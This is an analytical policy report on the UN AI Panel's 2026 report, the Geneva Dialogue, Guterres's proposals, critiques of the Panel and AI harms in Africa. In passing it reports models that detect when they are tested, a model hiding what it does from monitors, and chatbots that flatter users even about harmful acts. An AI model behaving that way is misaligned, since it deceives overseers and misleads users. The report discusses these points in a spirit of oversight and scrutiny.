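- **United States:** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.
- **France:** Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France (October 2026) in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*.
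- **Canada:** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring. The Panel also warned about "AI washing", where companies exaggerate what AI does, including when they announce layoffs.

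The panel's historical evidence on new jobs also needs careful reading. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy, which is the better source, makes a narrower claim, that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Neither figure shows how quickly new jobs would appear if AI replaced old ones.

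Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Middle estimates put GDP 5% to 7% higher after ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, but real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero.

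Firms often have to reorganise their work, train staff and improve their data before they benefit from a new technology. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Because of this delay, current data cannot show whether today's weak results will be followed by large gains or whether those gains will never come.

Bengio said at the launch that economists typically disagree because they imagine different futures for AI, but the report contains evidence against this. In a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, most of the disagreement remained even when everyone assumed the same rate of AI progress. Respondents differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb that progress. Better forecasts of AI would help, but probably wouldn't bring economists to agree.

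### The evidence dilemma

The Panel used the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem of making rules while the facts are still coming in. It works like this:

1. A government wants good evidence of a harm before it acts.
2. Researchers need time to gather it. A study of AI and jobs takes one or two years, according to Bengio.
3. In the meantime, developers release more capable models and more people use them, so the finished study describes older systems.
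4. If the government waits for conclusive evidence, it may be too late to prevent or reverse the harm.
5. If it acts early, its rules rest on weak evidence and may miss the real problem.

The argument is strongest for irreversible harms. It is weaker for something like a retraining programme, which a government can start small and change as results come in. The dilemma alone also does not favour early action, since mistaken rules can also do harm. Ressa nevertheless used it to argue for early action in Geneva, asking ministers not to wait for "certainty that will not arrive in time to matter", according to the United Nations transcript. Bengio gave more useful advice at the launch, saying that governments should look for decisions that make sense whether AI stalls, continues at its current pace or accelerates.

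Part of the delay is also avoidable. Companies already have data on how people use their systems, and Ressa suggested giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access to it in a way that protects privacy. That would shorten the second step without slowing AI development.

The Panel listed the areas where it could not draw confident conclusions. Apart from jobs and growth, they were:

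- how far AI could help non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons;
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals, which companies do not report in a standard way;
- the full effects of the supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware;
- whether governance works, since the members found more than 40 types of instrument but little evidence of their results;
- how effects on individuals add up to effects on a whole society.

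On biology, the members wrote that studies show AI gradually lowering the expertise people need, while the actual risk remains poorly understood. At least one experiment had contrary results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the evidence dilemma applies to it too.

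### The other report that Bengio chairs

The Panel's report is easy to confuse with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), another large assessment, which Bengio had published five months earlier.

| | Panel's Preliminary Report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | February 2026 |
| Who asked for it | The UN General Assembly | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit |
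| Experts | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed | More than 100 contributors, plus advisers whom 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Bengio's role | One of two co-chairs | Chair |

The Panel covered many more subjects, including farming, culture and human rights, in less time. The chair of the older series makes the final decision when its advisers cannot agree, under procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The Panel's members instead worked towards a broad consensus. A single chair can keep a text sharper, but a consensus of 40 people from 37 countries is harder for governments to dismiss as one person's opinion.

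The two reports agree about the main risks, but they are not independent confirmations of each other. They share a chair, and the Panel repeatedly cited the earlier report, including for the evidence dilemma. The Panel mainly added a wider range of subjects and the authority of a body that every UN member had a chance to vote on.

### Criticism of the Panel

Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations raised concerns about the Panel in June, before its report came out. He had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he pointed out that governments had set no rules of procedure, so the Panel's leaders had to write the rules and then apply them. He also counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The IPCC takes six to seven years over each round of reports, partly so that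 others can review the drafts. The Panel could not fit a comparable review into six weeks.

The most detailed criticism appeared on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that readers had no way to check the Panel's independence. They did not accuse any member of dishonesty, and Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. The Panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their donations, or published its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database.

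The Panel's existing rules partly address the criticism. The *FAQ*, which predates it, says that the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. This largely answers the worry that governments might filter the reports. Members must also disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but outsiders cannot read these disclosures and so cannot judge them.

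Tucker and colleagues also complained that the Panel warned about companies assessing themselves, then relied on evidence from companies and groups close to those companies. This is partly right, since the Panel's account of Mythos, for example, draws on Anthropic's publications. But software flaws are unusually easy for others to confirm, the Firefox figures came from Mozilla, and METR does not build AI models.

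Their criticism that the Panel smoothed over disagreement is fair for most of the text, which has no scale to show how confident the Panel is in each claim. It is less fair for the economics chapter, which presents conflicting studies and forecasts. They also thought the Panel should have built on existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act, instead of stressing how inadequate governance is. But the Panel's members had written that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

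The critics had a stronger case about priorities. They asked why catastrophic risk from the most advanced models was so prominent, and noted that this focus matched the research interests of some well-known members. The report does have long chapters on rights, culture and everyday harms, but the Panel never explained how it ranked its subjects. It had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for thematic briefs, but published its first one on loss of control. The Hugging Face incident was a good reason for that choice. Still, Oweke had noted that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel released this one as an unedited advance version.

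Four days after the brief, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties strengthen the case for publishing each member's declaration of interests, so that readers can compare those interests with the chapters the member helped write. The ties would not prove that anyone changed a finding.

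## What did Guterres ask governments and companies to do?

In his opening speech on 6 July, António Guterres asked companies to prove that their AI systems are safe for children and to publish the systems' environmental impact. He asked governments for common safety standards, human control over serious decisions and a ban on autonomous weapons. These requests are not binding, because the Secretary-General cannot impose rules and the Dialogue had no power to adopt his proposals.

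### The three warnings

Guterres based the speech on the Panel's report. At the report's launch on 1 July, he concluded from it that governments and people lose influence over AI the longer it advances without shared rules. He told governments, "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

In Geneva, Guterres warned about speed, power and truth. He said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI companies could reach people through the internet and phones they already had. He also worried, with more reason, that governments designed their institutions for machines that follow commands, while AI systems now write code, act online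 and make choices with less supervision.

Guterres warned that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that this will be harder to change the longer governments wait. He also repeated the Panel's findings on persuasive lies and on real evidence that people dismiss as fake, but left out the caveat about short-term effects.

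Guterres then set four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. On capacity, he promised proposals for a Global Fund for AI and asked states to support a new network of training centres. The table lists his other proposals, including the weapons ban, which he added separately from the four priorities.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Common baselines and test methods for frontier models | Governments and developers | None until governments adopt them |
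| AI Child Safety Pledge | Companies | Voluntary |
| Human decisions in high-stakes cases | Courts, hospitals, police and their governments | None, though national laws may already require it |
| AI Environmental Transparency Initiative | Major AI companies | Voluntary |
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | States | None until states agree a treaty, which would bind only those that join |

### Common standards for frontier models

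Guterres asked countries to agree on minimum standards for frontier models and on how to test them, measure risk and assign responsibility. A safety check in one country would then be useful in others. Without agreement, he said, a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and "protects no one". The claim that it protects no one is an exaggeration, since a strict national law can protect people in that country even if its neighbours' laws differ. He did not say what the standards should contain, who should write them or which models they should cover.

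Smaller groups have since made their own commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The United States otherwise kept to self-regulation. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak. It has no deadlines or common risk limits, and Google and Meta did not sign it.

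Developers therefore have at least two sets of voluntary commitments with different signatories. This is some progress on audits, but not the common baseline Guterres asked for.

### The AI Child Safety Pledge

The most specific proposal in the speech was a pledge with three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

1. No company should release such a system without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight.
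2. Companies must keep their AI from producing sexual images of children, and must find, report and delete any that appear.
3. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

The phrase "any system a child can reach" covers far more than products for children, because families share devices and children use general-purpose chatbots. Stronger protections for children can also make a product less useful for adults, as participants pointed out in UNICEF's *From principles to practice*. A company would have to either apply the rules to everyone or find out which users are children, which raises privacy problems.

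The second rule is the least controversial, and large companies had already accepted much of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary principles against AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2024, according to The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024). Detection is hardest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer being able to monitor their use.

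The third rule depends on a person being available to help. In a country without a staffed crisis line, a system that ends the conversation could leave a child more alone. Guterres did not say who would pay for the human support.

### The evidence on children

The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual images. According to three international organisations, about 1.2 million children in 11 countries said in 2025 that someone had used AI to make fake sexual images of them. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) takes this figure from an expert report that French President Emmanuel Macron received on 10 November. AI produces all of the newspaper's articles, so the details need some caution, but the figure was already in circulation. In some of the countries the share was one child in 25, or about one per classroom, according to The Hans India's *Macron defends EU AI rules*. The total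 is presumably extrapolated from surveys, and it would miss children who do not know that such images exist or do not want to talk about them.

Le Courrier de France reported a non-governmental organisation's estimate that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 of children. Grok's developer, xAI, responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, which reduces the number of people who can make such images but falls well short of zero tolerance.

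The evidence on chatbots and self-harm consists largely of individual cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot character on Character.AI. His mother alleged in a lawsuit that the chatbot had drawn him into an abusive emotional and sexual relationship. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s. Character.AI and Google settled the mother's lawsuit and others in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

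In a second American case, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he should not have used the service without his parents' consent. But the company had acknowledged in August 2025 that its protections can weaken in long conversations. This admission matters more for the pledge than the disputed facts of either case, because it identifies a specific fault that testers could look for before release, though tests made up of single questions would miss it.

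Commercial incentives are a reason for the tests to be independent. A study found that eleven models agreed with users much more often than people did, even about harmful acts, and that users who got this approval wanted to use the models again. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

Evidence of wider effects on children's minds is much weaker. The French presidency claimed on its website that chatbots reduce cognitive faculties by about 55%, but Le Courrier de France traced the number to a study of 54 adults in Boston. The researchers had measured how information moved between brain areas while people wrote an essay. A claim that 10.6% of French pupils are dependent on AI was based on 11 people in a survey of 107.

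5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* says the Panel's report supports safety by design (building in protections from the start) and assessments of how a system affects children's rights. 5Rights is a campaign group, and a Panel member, Sonia Livingstone, directs a research centre that carries its name, so it is not a neutral reader of the report. The Panel's caution about banning generative AI for all minors is compatible with the pledge, because Guterres asked for tests, not a ban.

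### Who has backed the pledge?

There appears to be no public list of governments or companies that have signed the pledge. Its main supporter is a coalition on children's rights and AI that France, Spain and Kenya launched on 7 July, the second day of the Dialogue. The pledge "will find its place within the coalition's work", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026).

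The ministry listed 18 member states, including Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Italy, Japan and South Korea. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not on the list. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists 17 member states, leaving out Malta, and mentions technology companies without naming any. By 22 September, 26 states and eight UN bodies supported the coalition's roadmap, according to the Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition* (2026). Australia had become a co-chair by then.

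Coalition members promised to share evidence, develop practical guidance and continue the work at the 2027 Dialogue, according to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Joining does not mean accepting the three rules, and none of these promises requires a government to stop a company from releasing an untested product.

Companies came closer to a commitment in Paris in November. On the 9th, Macron announced that they would accept the principle of an audit and "pre-certification" of models before children use them. The next day, the French presidency published a charter, *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), which is mostly about research. Le Courrier de France found that the charter does not contain the word "certification" and leaves pre-release tests to the companies,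 "where relevant". This is much weaker than the pledge's first rule, which requires independent oversight.

OpenAI announced in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* that it had signed the charter and promised $2 million for the coalition's research network. The researchers will control their own conclusions and publish negative results. Anthropic was also due to sign, according to Loupia (2026) in *Chatbots, jouets connectés*. Independent research would help create the tests the pledge needs, but it does not delay any product's release in the meantime.

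OpenAI had written in June that responsibility for young people's safety should not fall mainly on parents or on young people themselves. In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), it called for safeguards by default and an international institute on youth safety. That position is in tension with its defence in the Raine case.

Before the Dialogue, 5Rights and more than 120 organisations and experts urged governments to pass laws banning manipulative design and requiring proof of safety before companies launch systems likely to affect children. In a statement carried by Save the Children, 5Rights director Leanda Barrington Leach argued that companies will keep producing unsafe systems while they profit from speed, engagement and data extraction. If she is right, a voluntary pledge will work best on companies that already have little reason to build unsafe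 systems.

### Environmental disclosure

Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative in London on 23 June, two weeks before the Dialogue. He asked every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and to commit to powering all its data centres with renewable energy by 2030. According to the United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), the idea came from a report on AI's environmental costs by UN researchers led by Kaveh Madani. Madani said disclosure was in the industry's interest because it could correct false beliefs about AI's impact.

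In Geneva, Guterres said that data centres already use more electricity than most countries, though most countries are small. By 2030, he added, they could use more electricity than all but five countries, and enough water to meet the needs of sub-Saharan Africa's 1.3 billion people for a year. These figures cover all data centre use, including storing email and streaming films. Companies would have to disclose AI's share, among other things.

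The disclosure request is more useful than the 2030 target, at least at first. Fortune (2026) noted that governments and communities near data centres have put growing pressure on companies for standardised reports. But without the standard method that Wang Jian said was missing, figures from different companies would be hard to compare. Guterres did not say whether a company could meet the energy target by buying renewable certificates while its data centre runs on gas at night. Nuclear power would not count as renewable, although it emits little carbon.

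The initiative is voluntary, and the UN's announcement named no company that had joined. Guterres told the Dialogue that "a few companies have taken first steps", but he did not name them. E&E News noted in *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* that his term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking companies to join.

### Decisions for people to make

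On human rights, Guterres wanted people to make every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and policing, and to answer for it, though machines could inform them. He did not define "high-stakes", and that omission matters most in medicine. One of his examples of AI's benefits was a woman at a rural clinic whose scan is read in minutes and whose cancer is caught in time. If a doctor must confirm every result, that clinic still needs access to a doctor, and some of the time AI saved may be lost.

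A human decision is also not necessarily a better one, as the Panel's findings on human checks suggest. Accountability is a stronger argument for the rule, because a patient or defendant can ask a person for reasons, appeal and, if necessary, sue.

Guterres applied the same principle to war, calling for international law to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He defined these as machines that select a target and kill without human control and judgement. He acknowledged that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, but argued that the same models and chips were already in use on the battlefield. States discuss these weapons in other forums, and only states can agree to ban them.

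*From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), a UN News article reposted by Global Issues, describes killer robots as "already the norm" in war, a claim Guterres did not make in his speech. Military use of AI is much broader than weapons that choose their own targets, and a ban on those weapons would still allow, for example, AI that recommends targets to a human officer.

### Do such rules slow innovation?

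Tests take time, and a company that waits for them may lose customers to one that doesn't. Large developers can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones, so strict rules may also increase the concentration of power that Guterres warned about. Delay also harms people who would have benefited. Guterres complained that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and said that AI "does not have to wait".

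Guterres replied that "innovation needs guardrails". He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. He made a similar comparison for children, saying that nobody gives a child a medicine before someone has proved it safe. UN staff in Ukraine added a comparison with cars and traffic rules in *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

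The analogy is good in one important respect, because parents depend on others to check a language model just as passengers depend on others to check an engine. Aviation also shows that an industry can be large and inventive under strict safety rules. Nuclear energy is a poor example for his purpose, because critics of regulation often cite it as an industry that safety rules made slow and expensive.

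The comparison with medicine is weaker for testing methods. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, so researchers can give it to one group and compare the results with another group's. A chatbot can discuss anything, and its developer may change it several times a year. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Even in medicine, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the known risks, and doctors often prescribe children drugs that companies tested mainly on adults.

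AI regulators also have less time than aviation regulators had. According to the United Nations transcript, Annalena Baerbock, who spoke after Guterres, stressed urgency by pointing out that earlier technologies spread over years and that governments had deliberately slowed nuclear technology because of the danger of weapons. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from decades of accident investigations, so AI regulators would have to start with less knowledge than aviation regulators have now.

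These differences are a reason not to demand general proof that AI is safe, but they are a much weaker objection to narrow tests. An independent laboratory can check whether a chatbot still responds properly to a distressed teenager after three hours of conversation, and repeat the check after each major update. The analogy's bigger weakness is enforcement. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft and medicines regulators can refuse a drug, but the Child Safety Pledge sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Guterres's examples therefore support national laws better than they support the voluntary pledge he proposed.

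## Does the safety agenda overlook harms in Africa?

The safety agenda partly overlooks harms in Africa. Researchers who test advanced AI mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. They rarely check how a system performs in African languages or in countries with weak courts and regulators. The Panel did report several such harms, but speakers in Geneva spent most of the safety discussion on making countries' rules compatible, which left little time to discuss any harms.

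### The discussion in Geneva

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, co-led the third thematic discussion, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit alliance of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Speakers spent most of the time on interoperability, which the organisers had paired with safe systems, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

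Bogantes said that "the world does not need more AI principles" and that it needs a common way to prove that people follow the existing ones. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, gave an example of why that is difficult. His company tried to build an AI model that would match one set of rules to another, and found it much harder than expected. A company could meet one set's definition of "transparency" and fail another's. Ahmed said that the term means in the ISO standards that a company can explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it means that the company can produce evidence such as system logs.

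The proposals on testing were fairly similar to each other:

- Bogantes wanted countries to agree on a minimum before the 2027 Dialogue, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and tests in many languages. Later, they could recognise each other's tests and certificates.
- Finlay wanted companies to disclose more and independent evaluators to check what they disclose.
- France wanted governments to work together on independent evaluation of models before release.
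- Qinghua Lu, a Panel member from Australia, said that governments should set a risk threshold and not allow anyone to deploy a system above it. This is more than the Panel may recommend in its reports.

Several speakers also wanted countries to share reports of AI incidents. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates warned that a failure in one country could recur in another before regulators there heard about it. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, wanted each report to describe the people harmed as well as the model. Otherwise, investigators cannot tell whether a system fails some groups more than others.

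Speakers spent less time on loss of control. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report said keeping powerful agents under human control was an urgent problem. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, wanted stricter standards for more autonomous agents, similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Bogantes proposed that every agent have a verifiable identity and permissions that people can trace and revoke. The co-founder of Credo AI, a governance company, warned against leaving this until later. He said the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software, spread around the world in 18 months, and developers had to add proper authorisation rules afterwards.

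These measures would help with agents that people can identify and monitor, but would do less about a model that hides what it is doing. No speaker offered a solution to that problem.

Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, objected that people hear "safe" and think of catastrophes, when the most widespread harm, constant doubt about what is real, is already here. According to his group's tests, deepfake detection tools work worst for the people most at risk, particularly outside rich countries.

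### The critique from Africa

Three weeks later, Liz Orembo made a broader version of this argument in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She accepts that frontier risks are "legitimate concerns" but argues that safety researchers measure one category of risk and neglect another.

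She calls the first category model risks. These come from what a model can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system on real people. Her examples are:

- credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance;
- a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse;
- an automated welfare system with no way to appeal;
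- a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested.

A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms, because "risk is relational and does not reside in code alone".

Orembo's best argument is that international proposals take for granted working courts, strong data protection authorities, reliable electricity and formal jobs that generate records. Where these are missing, a company can publish the same transparency report and nothing happens, because a report protects people only if someone, such as a journalist, regulator or judge, acts on it. This argument is persuasive even for readers who doubt some of her examples, for which she gives no figures or named cases.

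Her criticism fits the AI safety institutes better than the Geneva session, where frontier dangers did not dominate either. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, often under voluntary agreements with the companies, though their work is changing. Lu told delegates that the institutes' international network had run a joint exercise in which each country tested models in different languages using a common method. Kenya belongs to the network, but Orembo is right that few other countries from the Global South do.

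She was not the first to raise the problem. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, moderated one of the session's two panels and warned against exporting the priorities of powerful countries under the name of interoperability. Other African groups have longer lists of harms than Orembo:

- The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) asks whose water will cool data centres, whose call-centre jobs chatbots will replace, and who will be profiled and monitored.
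- The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* demands a fair share of the economic value when developers use Africans' data and knowledge.
- Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) includes data, minerals and labour among the matters on which African countries should cooperate.

The table compares these concerns, and two from the Panel, with what the Panel reported.

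| Concern | Who raised it | What the Panel reported |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, including data labelling | Research ICT Africa | Data labelling is part of a supply chain whose full effects need more study |
| Surveillance and profiling | Orembo; University of Cape Town | AI makes it easier to monitor whole populations; no African case |
| Fraud in local languages | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | A hypothetical scam on East African mobile money platforms |
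| Election deepfakes | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Cases on several continents; no African election named |
| Mineral extraction | Research ICT Africa | Growing pressure on critical minerals; too little study of the supply chains |
| Data taken without benefit | Global Center on AI Governance | Wealth from AI is highly concentrated; no estimate of what Africa loses |

Most of this evidence is thin. That is consistent with Orembo's argument that researchers under-measure deployment risks because few of them work where the harms occur. She may be right, but the evidence would also be thin if some of the harms were rare. Only local research can settle the question, which is a good reason to fund it.

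### How "antibiotics" became "insecticides"

The best-documented case concerns Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes", and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

These examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which tested Google Translate. Some doctors use it when they have no interpreter. The researchers had it translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and another 500 into Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization public health information and half from discharge notes, the instructions patients take home from hospital.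 Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was. A doctor who speaks both languages then checked their judgements.

Google Translate changed "antibiotics" to "insecticide" when translating a hospital discharge note into Tigrinya. The translation said that intravenous insecticide had improved the patient's infection and that the hospital was sending the patient home with insecticide to take by mouth. The researchers rated the error life-threatening. Google Translate made the same mistake consistently, including in a public health text about sexually transmitted infections.

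Across both languages, 46.6% of the discharge note translations and 38.5% of the health information translations did not adequately convey the original meaning. In a pilot test with Arabic, a related language with far more digital text, the figure was 6%. Other errors were just as serious. For example, an instruction to put no weight on a limb was translated as an instruction to put weight on it.

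The likely cause is a shortage of text. Translation systems learn mainly from parallel text, the same sentences in two languages. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) reports that most studies of Tigrinya translation have had fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs. Few of those are likely to be about medicine. Nigatu and colleagues suggest that this shortage also explains errors with ordinary words. The English word "mass" can mean a lump in the body, but a system trained on little medical text in the target language may have learned only the sense of a collection.

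The researchers tried two fixes that did not require access to Google's model. First, they had a language model rewrite the English in simpler words. This removed some ambiguity but added new errors, such as changing a "stump" to the remaining part of the patient's hand when the note had not said which limb. Second, they translated the English into Arabic and then into Tigrinya, which cut the share of high-risk errors in the discharge notes by 6.8 percentage points. Neither fix solved the antibiotics problem, because the system did not have the right Tigrinya word. Clearer English can even make such an error more convincing, because the instruction to take insecticide is then fluent and unambiguous.

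The researchers suggest compiling a dictionary of medical terms and using it to improve the model. This would be cheap compared with most AI research and would address the type of error that caused most of the dangerous translations.

The case is limited evidence of harm in Africa. The researchers did not report that any patient had taken insecticide. They deliberately included sentences that Google Translate seemed to handle badly, so their error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The discharge notes came from a hospital in Boston, so they are a better guide to the risks for Tigrinya-speaking patients in the United States than in Eritrea. The health information is more relevant to Eritrea, and it contained the same error.

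The case also does not fit Orembo's argument well, although she uses it herself. The wrong word was in the system before any hospital used it, and a tester who spoke Tigrinya could have found it in a laboratory. In her terms, that is closer to a model risk than a deployment risk. Safety testers should therefore cover more languages, which is easier than reforming courts and welfare offices.

Stopping the use of machine translation would not necessarily be safer either, because where no interpreter is available, the alternative may be no explanation at all. The Panel concluded only that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless people have adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned. It gave a more encouraging example from Rwanda, where health workers responded positively to an AI application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. Their approval is a good sign,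 but it does not measure how often the translations were right.

### Why are models less safe in some languages?

The Panel also reported that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in low-resourced languages, which have little text for models to learn from, than in English. It did not say how large the difference is and said little about the cause, but there are two plausible explanations.

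The first problem, seen in the Tigrinya case, is that the model is too weak in the language to give a correct answer. The second is that its safeguards may not work in that language. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests partly on examples of such requests and good responses. If nearly all the examples are in English and a few other major languages, the model may not refuse the same request in Tigrinya. Testers may miss this because they also work mostly in English. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission made this point about testing at the launch of a research network, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

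Safeguards can also miss local forms of abuse. In the Panel's hypothetical scam, a filter designed around bank transfers and credit cards might not flag a fraudulent message about mobile money, even if it processed the language correctly.

More than 7,000 languages are in use, and the Panel cited an estimate that over 1,000 of them already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion in AI systems. It also cited studies in which the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages was not narrowing. Latvia's delegate said in the safety discussion that the gap was widening. The delegate added that the same text can take several times as many tokens in a small language, which makes AI more expensive to use.

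Latvia's experience also suggests that the number of speakers is not the main obstacle. Latvian has about 2 million speakers, far fewer than Tigrinya, but the EU supported the development of TildeOpen, an open-weight model that, according to the delegate, performs equally well in more than 30 European languages. Tigrinya has no comparable sponsor. Britain's minister said her government was working with partners on AI tools in more than 40 African languages and supporting 13 AI laboratories. This work may narrow the gap in usefulness, but the tools still need safety testing.

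### What African governments said

Only two African governments spoke in the safety discussion, and neither made Orembo's argument. The chairs also called Botswana and Togo, but they did not come forward.

South Africa raised concerns about bias, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and warned that AI governance could reinforce existing inequalities. Ethiopia described its national AI institute and a planned AI university, and argued that unequal access to technology and expertise keeps developing countries from taking part fully. Neither described a particular case of harm. Another speaker represented UN officials who work in Angola, Eswatini and other countries, but not the governments of those countries. No speaker in the transcript mentioned minerals or the workers who label data.

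Pakistan came closer to Orembo's argument than either African government did. Its delegate said that safety depends on language, culture and local conditions, and that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess".

In the plenary, the speakers from Kenya and Lesotho also concentrated on rules and capacity. Eswatini's request for audits and cross-border remedies was closer to the critique, since a person wrongly refused welfare by an automated system needs that kind of remedy. Kenya was more direct at the research network's launch, where, according to Digital Watch, its ambassador Philip Thigo criticised the exclusion of Global South countries from safety talks and said that safety should include environmental harms and bias.

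These speeches don't show that African governments consider the harms unimportant. A minister with three minutes to speak may choose to ask for money and training rather than describe failures at home. Some of the harms on Orembo's list would also be embarrassing to raise, because governments themselves run identity programmes and welfare systems.

The Panel addressed the critique better than the delegates did. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries. In addition to the Tigrinya case, it reported that dependence on foreign software, missing data and a limited capacity to respond leave the Global South especially exposed. It also noted that the 11 countries in the estimate of sexual deepfakes of children are all in the Global South. Still, it chose loss of control rather than any of these harms as the topic of its first thematic brief.

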